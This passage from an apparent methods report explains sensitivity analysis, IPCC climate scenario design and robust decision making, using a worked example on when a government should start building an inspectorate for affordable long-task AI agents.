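Changing one input at a time explores very little of the space of possible combinations. With three inputs, that space is a cube, and all the points the method produces lie inside the largest ball that fits in it, which takes up about half of the cube's volume. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space. The method never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together.

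Varying one input at a time can also miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The formula for *T* has no interactions because it adds two separate terms, so the method works well here. For example, cutting the doubling time from 8 months to 4 saves 20 months at any rate of cost decline.

But the government may care mainly about whether agents will reach this point within four years, the time it needs to build the inspectorate. Changing only the cost factor in the central future (8 months, tenfold) gives 7.5 or 4.7 years. Both are above four, so the analyst would conclude that the cost factor doesn't affect the answer. It does when the doubling time is 4 months (the top row of the table), because agents then take 5.9 years if costs fall threefold a year and 3.7 years if they fall tenfold.

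Variance-based sensitivity analysis, developed by the mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies all the inputs together. Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. The share that an input *X* explains on its own is

first-order index of *X* = variance of the average result for each value of *X* / variance of all results

In the table, the average *T* is 4.2 years for the 4-month row, 5.8 for the 8-month row and 7.5 for the 12-month row. These averages have a variance of 1.85, and all nine results have a variance of 3.33, so the doubling time explains 56% of the variation. For the four-year question, the analyst scores each future 1 if agents arrive in time and 0 if they do not, then repeats the calculation. Any variation that the inputs do not explain separately comes from their interaction.

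| Result | Doubling time alone | Cost decline alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until agents are able and affordable | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Whether this happens within four years | 57% | 14% | 29% |

An input's total index is its first-order index plus the contribution of its interactions with other inputs. For the four-year question, the total index of the cost decline is 43%, although the cost decline appeared to have no effect when varied alone.

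The standard calculation takes at least 1,000 × (*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, or about 43,000 for the 41 inputs in Lempert and colleagues' study. They used a version that could reuse their 5,000 Latin hypercube runs, and applied it to each strategy's regret, meaning how much worse the strategy did in a given future than the best available one. An input can have a large effect on the future without affecting which strategy is best, and regret leaves out such effects. Under the strict pollution limit, regret depended most on economic inputs. Under the limit that relaxed if it became too expensive, regret depended more on the environment and on the values and abilities of future decision-makers.

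In climate planning, *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) compares the two approaches on a flood-risk model from 1956 and shows that analysts can miss potentially important interactions when they vary one input at a time.

Varying one input at a time remains common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% of the sensitivity analyses used this method, which is adequate only for linear models. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method for valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment, and found that most also varied one input at a time. The inspectorate involves the same kind of timing question.

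Modellers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. They know what caused the change in the result, and moving many inputs together makes a model more likely to crash or give absurd results. Saltelli and colleagues see that as an advantage, because the crashes expose errors in the model.

### When the two rates depend on each other

The grid gives all nine combinations equal weight, as though the doubling time gave no information about the cost decline. In reality the two rates may be linked, and the direction of the link has a large effect on the spread:

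| Assumption | Futures that remain (years) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capability growth goes with fast cost decline | 3.02, 5.33, 9.19 | 3.0 to 9.2 |
| Fast capability growth goes with slow cost decline | 5.86, 5.33, 6.35 | 5.3 to 6.4 |

The average wait is 5.8 years in both cases and across the full grid. If the ability arrives early when the price falls fast, both waits are short or both are long, and a government that expected this link would have to prepare for anything from three years to nine. If the ability arrives early when the price falls slowly, the two waits largely offset each other, and a government could plan for a date about six years away with some confidence.

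The research feedback described earlier links fast with fast, while heavier use of computation on each task and rising chip rents link fast with slow. The first link seems more likely over several years, since research keeps making old methods cheaper while a shortage of chips eventually eases. If so, the full grid understates how often the extremes occur, because each extreme is one of nine futures in the grid but one of three when fast goes with fast.

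Analysts can build in such a link by ruling out certain combinations before they sample, or by removing futures afterwards. Lempert and colleagues removed futures based on population, because birth and death rates that were each reasonable could produce an absurd total. They kept only futures in which the world's richer region had 700 million to 1.5 billion people in 2050 and the poorer region had 7 to 15 billion. Of their 5,000 runs, 2,278 passed. A third option is to model the common cause, for example by sampling growth in research spending and using equations to calculate both rates from it.

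Linked inputs complicate the sensitivity analysis. If two rates are always fast together, an analyst cannot tell from the data which one caused an early date. The most widely used formulas for Sobol's indices do not work with dependent inputs, but Kozlova and Yeomans list several newer methods that calculate the indices directly from the inputs and results.

### Do the ranges determine the answer?

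Critics object that the analyst's choice of ranges can produce the result. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues, in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested this on the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water. They ran the same kind of sensitivity analysis on four sets of futures. One varied conditions around the recent past, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of the distant past, and one covered the ranges of all three. The choice of set changed which factors mattered most and how the rights holders ranked in their ability to cope. A family without stated probabilities therefore still contains assumptions about what is plausible.

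The objection also applies to the worked example. The slowest published estimates would justify lowering the minimum value of *a* from 3 to 2, which would raise the longest wait from 9.2 years to 11.6. The cost decline would then account for 75% of the variation instead of 44%, replacing the doubling time as the more important input. Changing this one number would therefore reverse the advice to an official deciding which rate to monitor.

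The boundary between success and failure comes from the equation, so unlike these percentages, it stays the same whatever ranges the analyst chooses. At a doubling time of 4 months, agents arrive within four years if costs fall by a factor of more than about 7 a year. At 8 months, costs would have to fall more than a thousandfold a year. At 12 months, agents cannot arrive within four years, because the five doublings alone take five years. Officials can compare these thresholds with new measurements or with their own beliefs.

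This answers only part of the objection, because an analyst who starts the range of *D* at 8 months will find no future in which agents arrive within four years and may never look for the boundary. Wide ranges reduce that risk, and repeating the analysis with different ranges shows which findings depend on the ranges chosen. Agents arrive within four years in two of the nine futures, but this doesn't mean there is a 22% chance that they will, because the share of futures with an outcome is not the probability of that outcome.

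### Can thousands of runs share one error?

More runs cannot correct a wrong equation. The solar cost projections, which all missed in the same direction, are a warning. Moallemi and colleagues report that exploratory studies have usually varied only the input parameters and paid little attention to equations and theories. A large ensemble built this way can look thorough even if every run contains the same mistake.

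A detailed model can have this problem too. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a simulation of 162 countries. In its equations, markets and prices kept working throughout the century. Some participants in the debate feared that institutions would collapse, but no choice of inputs could produce that future. The model could not test whether a policy would prevent such a collapse, so the researchers did not use it.

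Defenders of exploratory modelling reply that a thousand similar runs are not a thousand pieces of evidence. That is right, but officials who see a chart of 5,000 futures may still trust it more because of its size. Varying the equations is a better answer. In the example, letting the two waits overlap raises the number of futures that arrive within four years from two to four. Changing the ranges could not have shown that a future with a doubling time of 8 months and a tenfold fall in costs might arrive that soon.

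Using several models helps less if they rely on the same data. Two models of AI progress that start from the same time-horizon measurements will share any error in them. Lempert and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't depend on the modellers' own imagination. People who disagree with the analysis describe a future they consider plausible, and the analyst tries to reproduce it. If no combination of inputs and equations can reproduce it, the analyst has to change the model.

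## How climate policy organises its scenarios, and whether to give them probabilities

Climate researchers need scenarios that thousands of people can share, whereas a ministry that builds a scenario family for its own use can pick whatever futures suit its decision. An economist estimates how much carbon dioxide the world will emit, a physicist calculates how much those emissions will warm the planet, and an agronomist works out how the warming will affect wheat harvests. If each assumes a different future, nobody can combine their results. The IPCC has therefore arranged common scenarios since its first assessment in 1990. Researchers have argued for more than two decades over whether to say how likely each scenario is.

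### Crossing societies with levels of warming

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contained 40 scenarios for the twenty-first century, produced with six computer models. The scenarios were based on four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people prioritised the economy or the environment.

Each scenario paired a type of society with an emissions path, but the same type of society could follow more than one path. An inventive society, for example, might run on coal or on solar power. Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues (2024) recall in *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* that one storyline of rapid technical progress had low-, medium- and high-emission versions.

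*Scenarios* (2022), a Cambridge University Press chapter on the IPCC, describes how researchers split the scenarios into two parts after 2005. One part, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), describes the atmosphere. Each RCP leads to a given level of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. The first four were RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5, and a higher number means more warming.

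Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how society might develop in a world without climate change or climate policy. Each combines a storyline with figures such as population and economic growth. The five SSPs are sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5).

A matrix crosses the five SSPs with seven levels of forcing. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines a middle-of-the-road society with a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre at the end of the century. To fill a cell, a modeller enters the figures from one SSP into an IAM and calculates emissions without climate policy. The modeller then adds policy, usually a carbon price, until emissions are low enough for the chosen forcing level. Some cells have no scenarios.

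Separating the axes saved time because climate modellers could start work with the RCPs while other researchers were still writing the SSPs. The head start mattered because Earth system models, large simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, are slow and expensive to run.

The matrix also makes results easier to compare. A team studying deaths from heat can hold the forcing constant and change the society, so that any difference in deaths comes from things like income and health care, or it can hold the society constant and change the forcing to isolate the effect of the climate. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, researchers commonly take one climate outcome, such as that of SSP2-4.5, and use it while varying population, income and inequality.

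The two axes aren't fully independent, however. Air pollution and land use affect the climate, and both depend on the kind of society. Warming also harms economies, but the scenarios leave this out. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, explain that including it would make impact researchers count the damage twice. The economy in a very hot scenario therefore grows as though the heat did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that their scenarios are plausible only on that assumption, which matters most for the hottest scenarios.

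Sharing scenarios also takes a lot of coordination. *Scenarios in IPCC assessments* (Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023, the chapters on physical climate used the latest simulations, while nearly all the available research on impacts still used the previous generation. Impact researchers could start only after the last climate simulations, which came five years after the first IAM runs.

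### What the newest scenarios changed

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The seventh round, CMIP7, started in 2026 and uses seven new scenarios named after their emissions. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates the warming from each one using 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with the evidence on past warming.

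| Scenario | What happens | SSP and IAM | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current policies | SSP3, GCAM | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP5, WITCH | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2, IMAGE | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP2, COFFEE | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
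| Low | Policy aims to keep warming likely below 2 °C | SSP2, MESSAGE | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5 °C, then removals exceed emissions | SSP2, AIM | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming overshoots 1.5 °C by as little as plausible | SSP1, REMIND | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The largest change is at the high end of the range, which had barely moved in the three previous generations of scenarios. The new High scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming, compared with 4.7 °C in the same climate model for SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario in the previous generation. Emissions in High total about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as in SSP5-8.5.

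Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. They also dropped the scenarios in which no country has any climate policy. The new scenarios start from current policies, which governments then strengthen, keep or weaken.

Very high warming is possible even without very high emissions. The range for the Medium scenario extends to 3.9 °C, well above the central estimate for High, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Warming in the High scenario also continues after 2100, towards the levels that the older extreme scenarios reached sooner.

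Each of the seven scenarios comes from a different IAM. Part of the gap between High and Medium may therefore be due to differences between GCAM and IMAGE rather than the policies. The organisers asked for more than one team to produce each scenario, so researchers will be able to check how much the choice of model matters.

### Why the IPCC's database is not a sample of the future

Seven scenarios are too few for comparing climate policies, so the IPCC also collects scenarios from modelling teams. Its sixth assessment drew on more than 2,000. The IPCC and others use statistics from this collection to set targets, such as the year by which global emissions should reach net zero.

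*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Teams submit whatever they have produced for their own projects, and nobody designed the collection to cover the possible futures evenly. A common result may therefore only show that one team ran its model many times. Of the 1,202 scenarios for which the sixth assessment estimated warming, more than 90% used SSP2, the middle-of-the-road society. Most modelling groups use SSP2 as their default, so its share of the scenarios is not its probability.

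Nappo explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that the IPCC accepts any number of scenarios from each model, as long as each one passes basic checks such as covering the main indicators and matching historical data. The IPCC keeps the collection open so that it does not have to decide whose futures deserve attention, which is a political choice as well as a scientific one. Nappo objects that an open collection still serves some users better than others, because it leaves out part of the range of possible futures and includes little information about individual countries.

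An invented example shows how much the mix of submissions can matter. Suppose three groups of AI forecasters submit simulations of when an agent will be able to do a 32-day job at an affordable price. Group A submits 80 simulations, and the agent arrives within four years in 60 of them. Groups B and C submit 10 simulations each, and in each group the agent arrives within four years in two of them.

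| How the simulations count | Share that arrive within four years |
|---|---|
| Every simulation equally | 64% |
| Every group equally | 38% |
| B and C together count as one group, because their models are nearly the same | 48% |

Beath and colleagues propose a systematic way to make such choices. Their method weights each scenario by its relevance to the question, its technical quality, and its diversity, meaning how much it adds to what the other scenarios show. The IPCC had previously handled these problems case by case. For its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions were almost identical, but used them for other purposes.

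When Beath and colleagues applied their weights to the latest IPCC database, the models and studies with the most scenarios had less influence on the results, and the net-zero dates differed from those the IPCC had reported. The published dates therefore depended partly on who submitted scenarios. The reweighted dates depend on the choice of weights, but the method makes that choice visible.

Weighting can't supply futures that nobody has modelled. If only a few scenarios explore a world of regional rivalry, giving them more weight makes the statistics depend on those few. New scenarios are a better remedy. The IAMC, the association of IAM researchers, is collecting them for the next IPCC assessment, and particularly encourages ones that are not middle of the road in its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*. As before, any modelling team can submit scenarios,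 so the new database will have some of the same problems as the old one.

### Varying the same inputs in six models

Researchers can learn more from a designed experiment. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) varied the same three inputs in six integrated assessment models: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles).

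Each team ran its model for five values of each input, or 125 combinations. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results. The formulas reproduced more than 99.5% of the variance in warming. Because a computer could evaluate them almost instantly, the researchers could draw a million combinations of inputs and estimate the outcome in every model, including those too slow to run that many times.

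Gillingham and colleagues drew values from probability distributions. They based the population distribution on existing expert projections and the climate sensitivity distribution on a published study. They found no suitable distribution for long-run economic growth, so they surveyed economists and combined 13 complete answers.

Without new climate policy, median warming in 2100 was 3.8 °C, averaged across the six models, with a 5% chance of more than 5.5 °C. The models largely agreed, with medians from 3.6 °C to 4.2 °C. The standard deviation of the models' average results was only 0.26 °C, compared with 0.95 °C for all the results together, so differences between models account for about 7% of the variance. Judging the uncertainty by how much the models disagreed would have understated it by a factor of almost four.

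The models' estimates varied much more for the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Only three of the six models calculate it. Their medians were $2, $15 and $18 a tonne, and differences between models accounted for about two thirds of the variance. The model with the $2 median uses a different equation to convert warming into economic damage.

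Gillingham and colleagues conclude that parametric uncertainty matters more than structural uncertainty for every outcome except the social cost of carbon. For warming, this may understate structural uncertainty, because differences among the six models don't measure errors in the assumptions they share. The researchers suspect that the models' baselines are similar partly because modelling teams have compared results for years and revised their models to match.

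Another problem was that the teams chose their 125 combinations before the survey of economists was finished, and the economists' range of growth rates turned out to be wider. The fastest 17% of growth rates were higher than any the models had run, so the formulas had to extrapolate. A check with one model showed that its formula overestimated warming at the very highest rates because it did not account for fossil fuels running out.

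A similar experiment with AI models would need inputs that all of them can use. Gillingham and colleagues hoped to vary the cost of clean technology, but they found no measure that was broad enough and worked in all six models. Productivity growth was also difficult because the models represent technical change in different ways, so each team adjusted its own settings until output per person grew at the required rate.

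AI modellers could do the same with effective compute. They could adjust the settings of GATE and the AI Futures Model until effective compute grew at an agreed rate in both, then compare how much work AI automates in each. The choice of equations might affect the results more than it did for warming. When the AI Futures Model replaced the equations behind AI 2027, the forecast for automated coding moved by several years.

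### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In its 2000 report, the IPCC chose not to assign probabilities to its 40 scenarios. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and others disagreed. They argued, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), that decision-makers would then assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques that help experts control well-known biases. A city building a sea wall has to choose a height, and any height reflects some view of which futures are worth paying to prepare for.

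By contrast, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. The IPCC's summary of this side of the debate adds that under deep uncertainty, experts' probabilities may misrepresent what they know.

Climate sensitivity is a physical property of the planet that scientists can estimate from temperature records, but future emissions also depend on human choices, including laws that governments have not yet passed. The scenarios may influence those laws. A published probability that emissions will stay high could persuade a government to act, which would make the probability wrong.

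Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, look for a use of probabilities that doesn't require experts to agree on them. They distinguish between probability as a factual claim, for example that the climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5 °C than 4.5 °C, and probability as a way to summarise many model runs, for example that policy A beats policy B for anyone who thinks the sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5 °C than below it. People who disagree about the sensitivity can still accept the second statement and use it to see which belief would change the decision.

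Lempert and colleagues warn that readers may mistake the second kind of statement for the first, because people tend to treat any distribution as a true description of the future. But they accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful where science can define the problem well, or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

The CMIP7 scenarios have no probabilities attached because their designers think estimating them takes subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. The designers do define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Hausfather's warming ranges give probabilities for the climate's response to each emissions path, but not for the path itself. This seems sensible, because there is evidence to support probabilities for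 the climate's response, while the emissions path depends on policy.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

A scenario with no stated likelihood can be misread, as RCP8.5 was. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers chose it to represent the high end of the scenarios without climate policy. It was at about the 90th percentile of those available at the time. Many people nevertheless came to call it "business as usual", the path the world would follow if governments did nothing new.

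Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who produced the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. Similarly, *Scenarios* reports that researchers in the 1990s often used one high-emission scenario as their baseline, despite advice to use all six in the set.

Critics became more vocal from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

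There are reasonable arguments for continuing to simulate very high emissions, even if they are unlikely. A strong warming signal is easier to distinguish from natural variation, which helps scientists study how the climate works. Meinshausen and colleagues add that a very high emissions scenario can stand in for moderate emissions in an unusually sensitive climate in stress tests, until researchers have simulated that case directly. They also propose keeping a scenario with emissions well above those expected under current policies, to show a world that could have been.

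The label also affects how people measure progress. Warming under current policies is about 1.7 °C lower than in RCP8.5, the old high-end scenario. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that only around 0.7 °C of this difference is real progress from climate policy and clean energy, because the average scenario without new policy led to about 3.5 °C. The rest arises because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5.

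The confusion has also had political effects. After the CMIP7 designers dropped the old high-end scenario, President Trump wrote that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Years of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" had made the accusation easier to believe, even though a scenario is not a projection of what will happen.

This episode supports Schneider's prediction that users will supply their own probabilities if experts don't. But a numerical probability may not have been accurate. When RCP8.5 came out, emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and most IAMs assumed that solar power would stay expensive, so a distribution based on those models would probably have given too much weight to high emissions. A label such as "higher than about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy" would have been true and would have made the misreading much harder. It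 would also have needed a note that the 90% was a share of published scenarios, not the probability that emissions would be lower.

### Shared scenarios and probabilities for AI

The SSPs are meant to cover the main ways society could develop this century, but they include little about AI. Carlsen and colleagues raised this problem in a 2024 commentary in the journal *One Earth*. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), they argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

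AI could make the economy grow much faster than climate scenarios allow for. In a check with one model, Gillingham and colleagues tested growth of up to 6.1% a year, averaged to 2100. GATE produces growth above 10% a year while AI is automating work. Growth that fast may not last a century, and GATE's results may be much too high, but climate scenarios that leave out this possibility cover a narrower range of futures than they appear to.

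AI researchers could build a matrix of their own. One axis would have a few paths for capability and cost, and the other would describe how society regulates and adopts AI. A labour economist, a hospital regulator and an electricity planner could then all use the same path and combine their results. The axes would be harder to separate than in climate research, because regulation and adoption affect the revenue that pays for AI research. Some cells might be impossible, such as one that combines strict limits on AI use with the fastest growth in capability.

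The set would also need frequent updates. Climate researchers took five years to get from their first IAM runs to their last climate simulations. If the price of an ability falls fivefold a year, it falls about 3,000-fold in that time.

AI forecasters have been more willing than the IPCC to use probabilities. The AI Futures Model draws its settings from probability distributions, and in 38% of its simulations progress accelerates without extra chips. That figure is therefore a degree of belief, and it is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

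Giving each rate its own distribution is not enough either. In the worked example with nine futures, the 32-day agent arrives within four years only if the time horizon doubles every 4 months and costs fall at least tenfold a year. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

- **Doubling time:** 60% for 4 months, 30% for 8 months and 10% for 12 months.
- **Yearly fall in cost:** 30% for threefold, 50% for tenfold and 20% for thirtyfold.

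The chance of an early arrival still depends on how the two rates are linked:

| Link between the rates | Chance of arriving within four years |
|---|---|
| Fast capability growth goes with fast cost decline as often as possible | 60% |
| No link | 42% |
| Fast capability growth goes with slow cost decline as often as possible | 30% |

If the two rates are not linked, the chance that both are fast is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The other two figures use the same probabilities for each rate but pair the values differently. Links between inputs mattered less in the climate study. When Gillingham and colleagues assumed a perfect link between population and productivity growth in one model, the standard deviation of warming changed by only 9%. The AI example is more sensitive because it covers only the scenarios in which both rates are fast.

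A second forecaster might give the 4-month doubling time a probability of only 20%. With no link between the rates, the chance of an early arrival would then be 14% instead of 42%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 28%, which neither forecaster believes. Publishing both distributions, along with the assumed link, would be more useful because the government could see whether the disagreement changes when it should start building the inspectorate.

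Forecasters could also follow the division in Hausfather's warming ranges. They have data on how fast algorithms and chips improve, so they can give those rates probability distributions. For policy choices, such as whether governments restrict chip exports or slow AI development, they could describe a few paths without assigning them probabilities and give a separate distribution of arrival dates for each.

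## Testing strategies across many futures

Forecasters can disagree about how fast AI will improve and still want the government to take the same next step. In the worked example, two people who expect an affordable 32-day agent in three years and six years respectively could both want to start building the inspectorate today. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) look for such agreement, starting from the plans under discussion.

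Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call testing strategies across many futures running the analysis "backward". Usually, experts first agree on a prediction and then pick the plan that suits it. If they can't agree on a prediction, they never get to discussing the plan.

### The RDM cycle

A water plan from southern California shows how the steps fit together. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier, planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water to serve a growing population. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

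Managers and analysts first framed the decision by listing the agency's goals, the actions it could take and the things it couldn't predict, such as the future climate and the price of imported water. They also defined failure as any future in which the plan's total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

The analysts then ran the plan in 200 futures, and it failed in about 120 of them. Next they looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain inputs, three mattered, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of that water reaching the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imports than expected. (Analysts usually do this search with an algorithm, a technique called scenario discovery.)

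In the fourth step, RAND tested six alternative plans to compare their trade-offs. The plans that failed least often were generally the hardest to carry out. In the last step, the agency revised its plan to recycle more water, store more in wet years and include regular reviews, which cut the number of failures from 120 to 25. The reviews accounted for most of the reduction, since adding them to the original plan cut the failures to about 30.

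### Two start dates in nine futures

The inspectorate will be ready in year 4 if the government starts building it now, and in year 7 if the government waits until year 3. The country needs it in year *T*, when the 32-day agent becomes affordable. Suppose each year of delay after *T* costs 5, because organisations are using untested agents, and each year of readiness before *T* costs 2, because inspectors have little to do. The units are invented and could stand for hundreds of millions of pounds.

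| Time horizon doubles every | Cost falls each year by a factor of | *T* (years) | Loss if the government starts now | Loss if it starts in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 | 3.02 | 4.9 | 19.9 |
| 4 months | 10 | 3.67 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| 8 months | 30 | 4.69 | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| 8 months | 10 | 5.33 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 4 months | 3 | 5.86 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 30 | 6.35 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 10 | 7.00 | 6.0 | 0 |
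| 8 months | 3 | 7.53 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 3 | 9.19 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| **Average** | | | **4.7** | **7.9** |

Starting now is better in the first five futures, and waiting is better in the last four. The two choices cost the same when 2(*T* − 4) = 5(7 − *T*), or *T* ≈ 6.14 years, so waiting is better only if the agent arrives later than that.

Waiting can save the government at most 6, by avoiding three years of idle inspectors at 2 a year, but it can lose up to 15, from three extra years of untested agents at 5 a year. Officials may dispute these figures, but with the nine futures weighted equally, starting now keeps the lower average loss as long as each year late adds at least 1.3 times as much loss as each year early.

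### Regret and satisficing

A large loss doesn't always mean that the government chose badly. In the fastest future it loses 4.9 even if it starts today, because no available plan would have been ready in time. Regret removes the part of the loss that nobody could have avoided:

regret of a strategy in a future = its loss there − the smallest loss that any available strategy has there

In the fastest future, starting now has no regret and waiting has a regret of 19.9 − 4.9 = 15. In the slowest, starting now has a regret of 10.4 − 4.4 = 6 and waiting has none. The rule called minimax regret compares strategies by their worst case:

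choose the strategy whose largest regret, across all the futures, is smallest

Starting now has a largest regret of 6 and waiting has one of 15, so the rule favours starting now.

Satisficing means meeting a set standard in as many futures as possible:

satisficing score = number of futures in which the loss is at or below the standard / number of futures

The California water agency used satisficing when it counted the futures in which its plan cost too much. The result depends on the standard, and people can reasonably want different ones. A health ministry might insist that the inspectorate open no more than a year late, while a finance ministry might refuse to pay for more than two and a half years of idle inspectors.

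| Measure | Start now | Start in year 3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4.7 | 7.9 | Start now |
| Largest loss | 10.4 | 19.9 | Start now |
| Largest regret | 6 | 15 | Start now |
| Futures with a loss of 5 or less | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Start now |
| Futures with a loss of 1.5 or less | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | Wait |
| Futures in which it opens at most a year late | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Start now |
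| Futures in which it opens at most two and a half years early | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Wait |

The two ministries would reach opposite conclusions from the same nine futures, even if they agreed on every forecast.

The analysts would then revise the options. One compromise is to start in a year. Its average loss is 4.5, slightly less than for starting now, and its largest regret is 5 when all three options are compared. However, the inspectorate would open almost two years late in the fastest future, which the health ministry would reject.

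Regret also depends on which strategies are available. If the government could start on any date, a perfectly timed start would cost nothing in the slowest future, and the largest regret of starting now would rise from 6 to 10.4. Analysts can therefore make a plan look better by leaving out the strongest alternatives.

### What an official would have to believe in order to wait

Instead of asking experts for the probability of each future, analysts can calculate how likely some futures would have to be to change the decision. In the three futures with a 12-month doubling time, waiting saves an average of 4.5. In the other six it costs an average of 7.0 more. If *p* is the probability of a 12-month doubling time, and the futures within each group are equally likely, waiting has the lower expected loss when

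4.5 × *p* > 7.0 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* has to be at least about 61%. An official who wants to wait doesn't need an exact forecast, but does need to think a 12-month doubling time is more likely than not. Since the time horizons of recent models have doubled in about four months or less, that official is expecting a sharp slowdown and can be asked to explain why.

The 61% threshold depends on which other doubling times are possible. It falls to 42% if the only alternative to 12 months is 8 months, and rises to 70% if the only alternative is 4 months. Beliefs about cost matter too. For someone sure that costs will fall only threefold a year, waiting is better unless the chance of a 4-month doubling time is above 75%.

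The two invented forecasters who disagreed about an early arrival are closer on policy than on probabilities. One put the chance of an affordable agent within four years at 42% and the other at 14%. The first should clearly favor starting now, and so should the second, unless they also give the 12-month doubling time a probability above about 57%.

The US Congress had a similar problem in 2007, when it debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance and wanted to know if the guarantee would save taxpayers money. RAND's analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs, and Lempert and colleagues report that two of the inputs mattered most. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 2001. The other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay.

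The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay no compensation. If they had assumed almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Only RAND itself is cited for the claim that its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but the analysis did expose an assumption that many people found unrealistic.

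### A case with uncertain technology costs

In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early form of RDM to study whether governments should both tax carbon and subsidise clean technology. In textbook economics, a tax alone is better because it lets companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions. A subsidy could help, though, if the cost of clean technology follows Wright's law and falls only as people buy more of it.

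Robalino and Lempert compared four policies: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together. They built a model in which many simulated producers chose between technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers knew little about a new technology until they tried it or heard from others who had. Depending on the model's settings, the technology's cost could fall a lot or hardly at all as more producers adopted it.

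The model had 30 uncertain inputs. To rule out absurd futures, the researchers kept only those that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and they didn't let any technology spread faster than the fastest on record. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all of them matched the past, their emissions around 2050 differed by up to a factor of ten.

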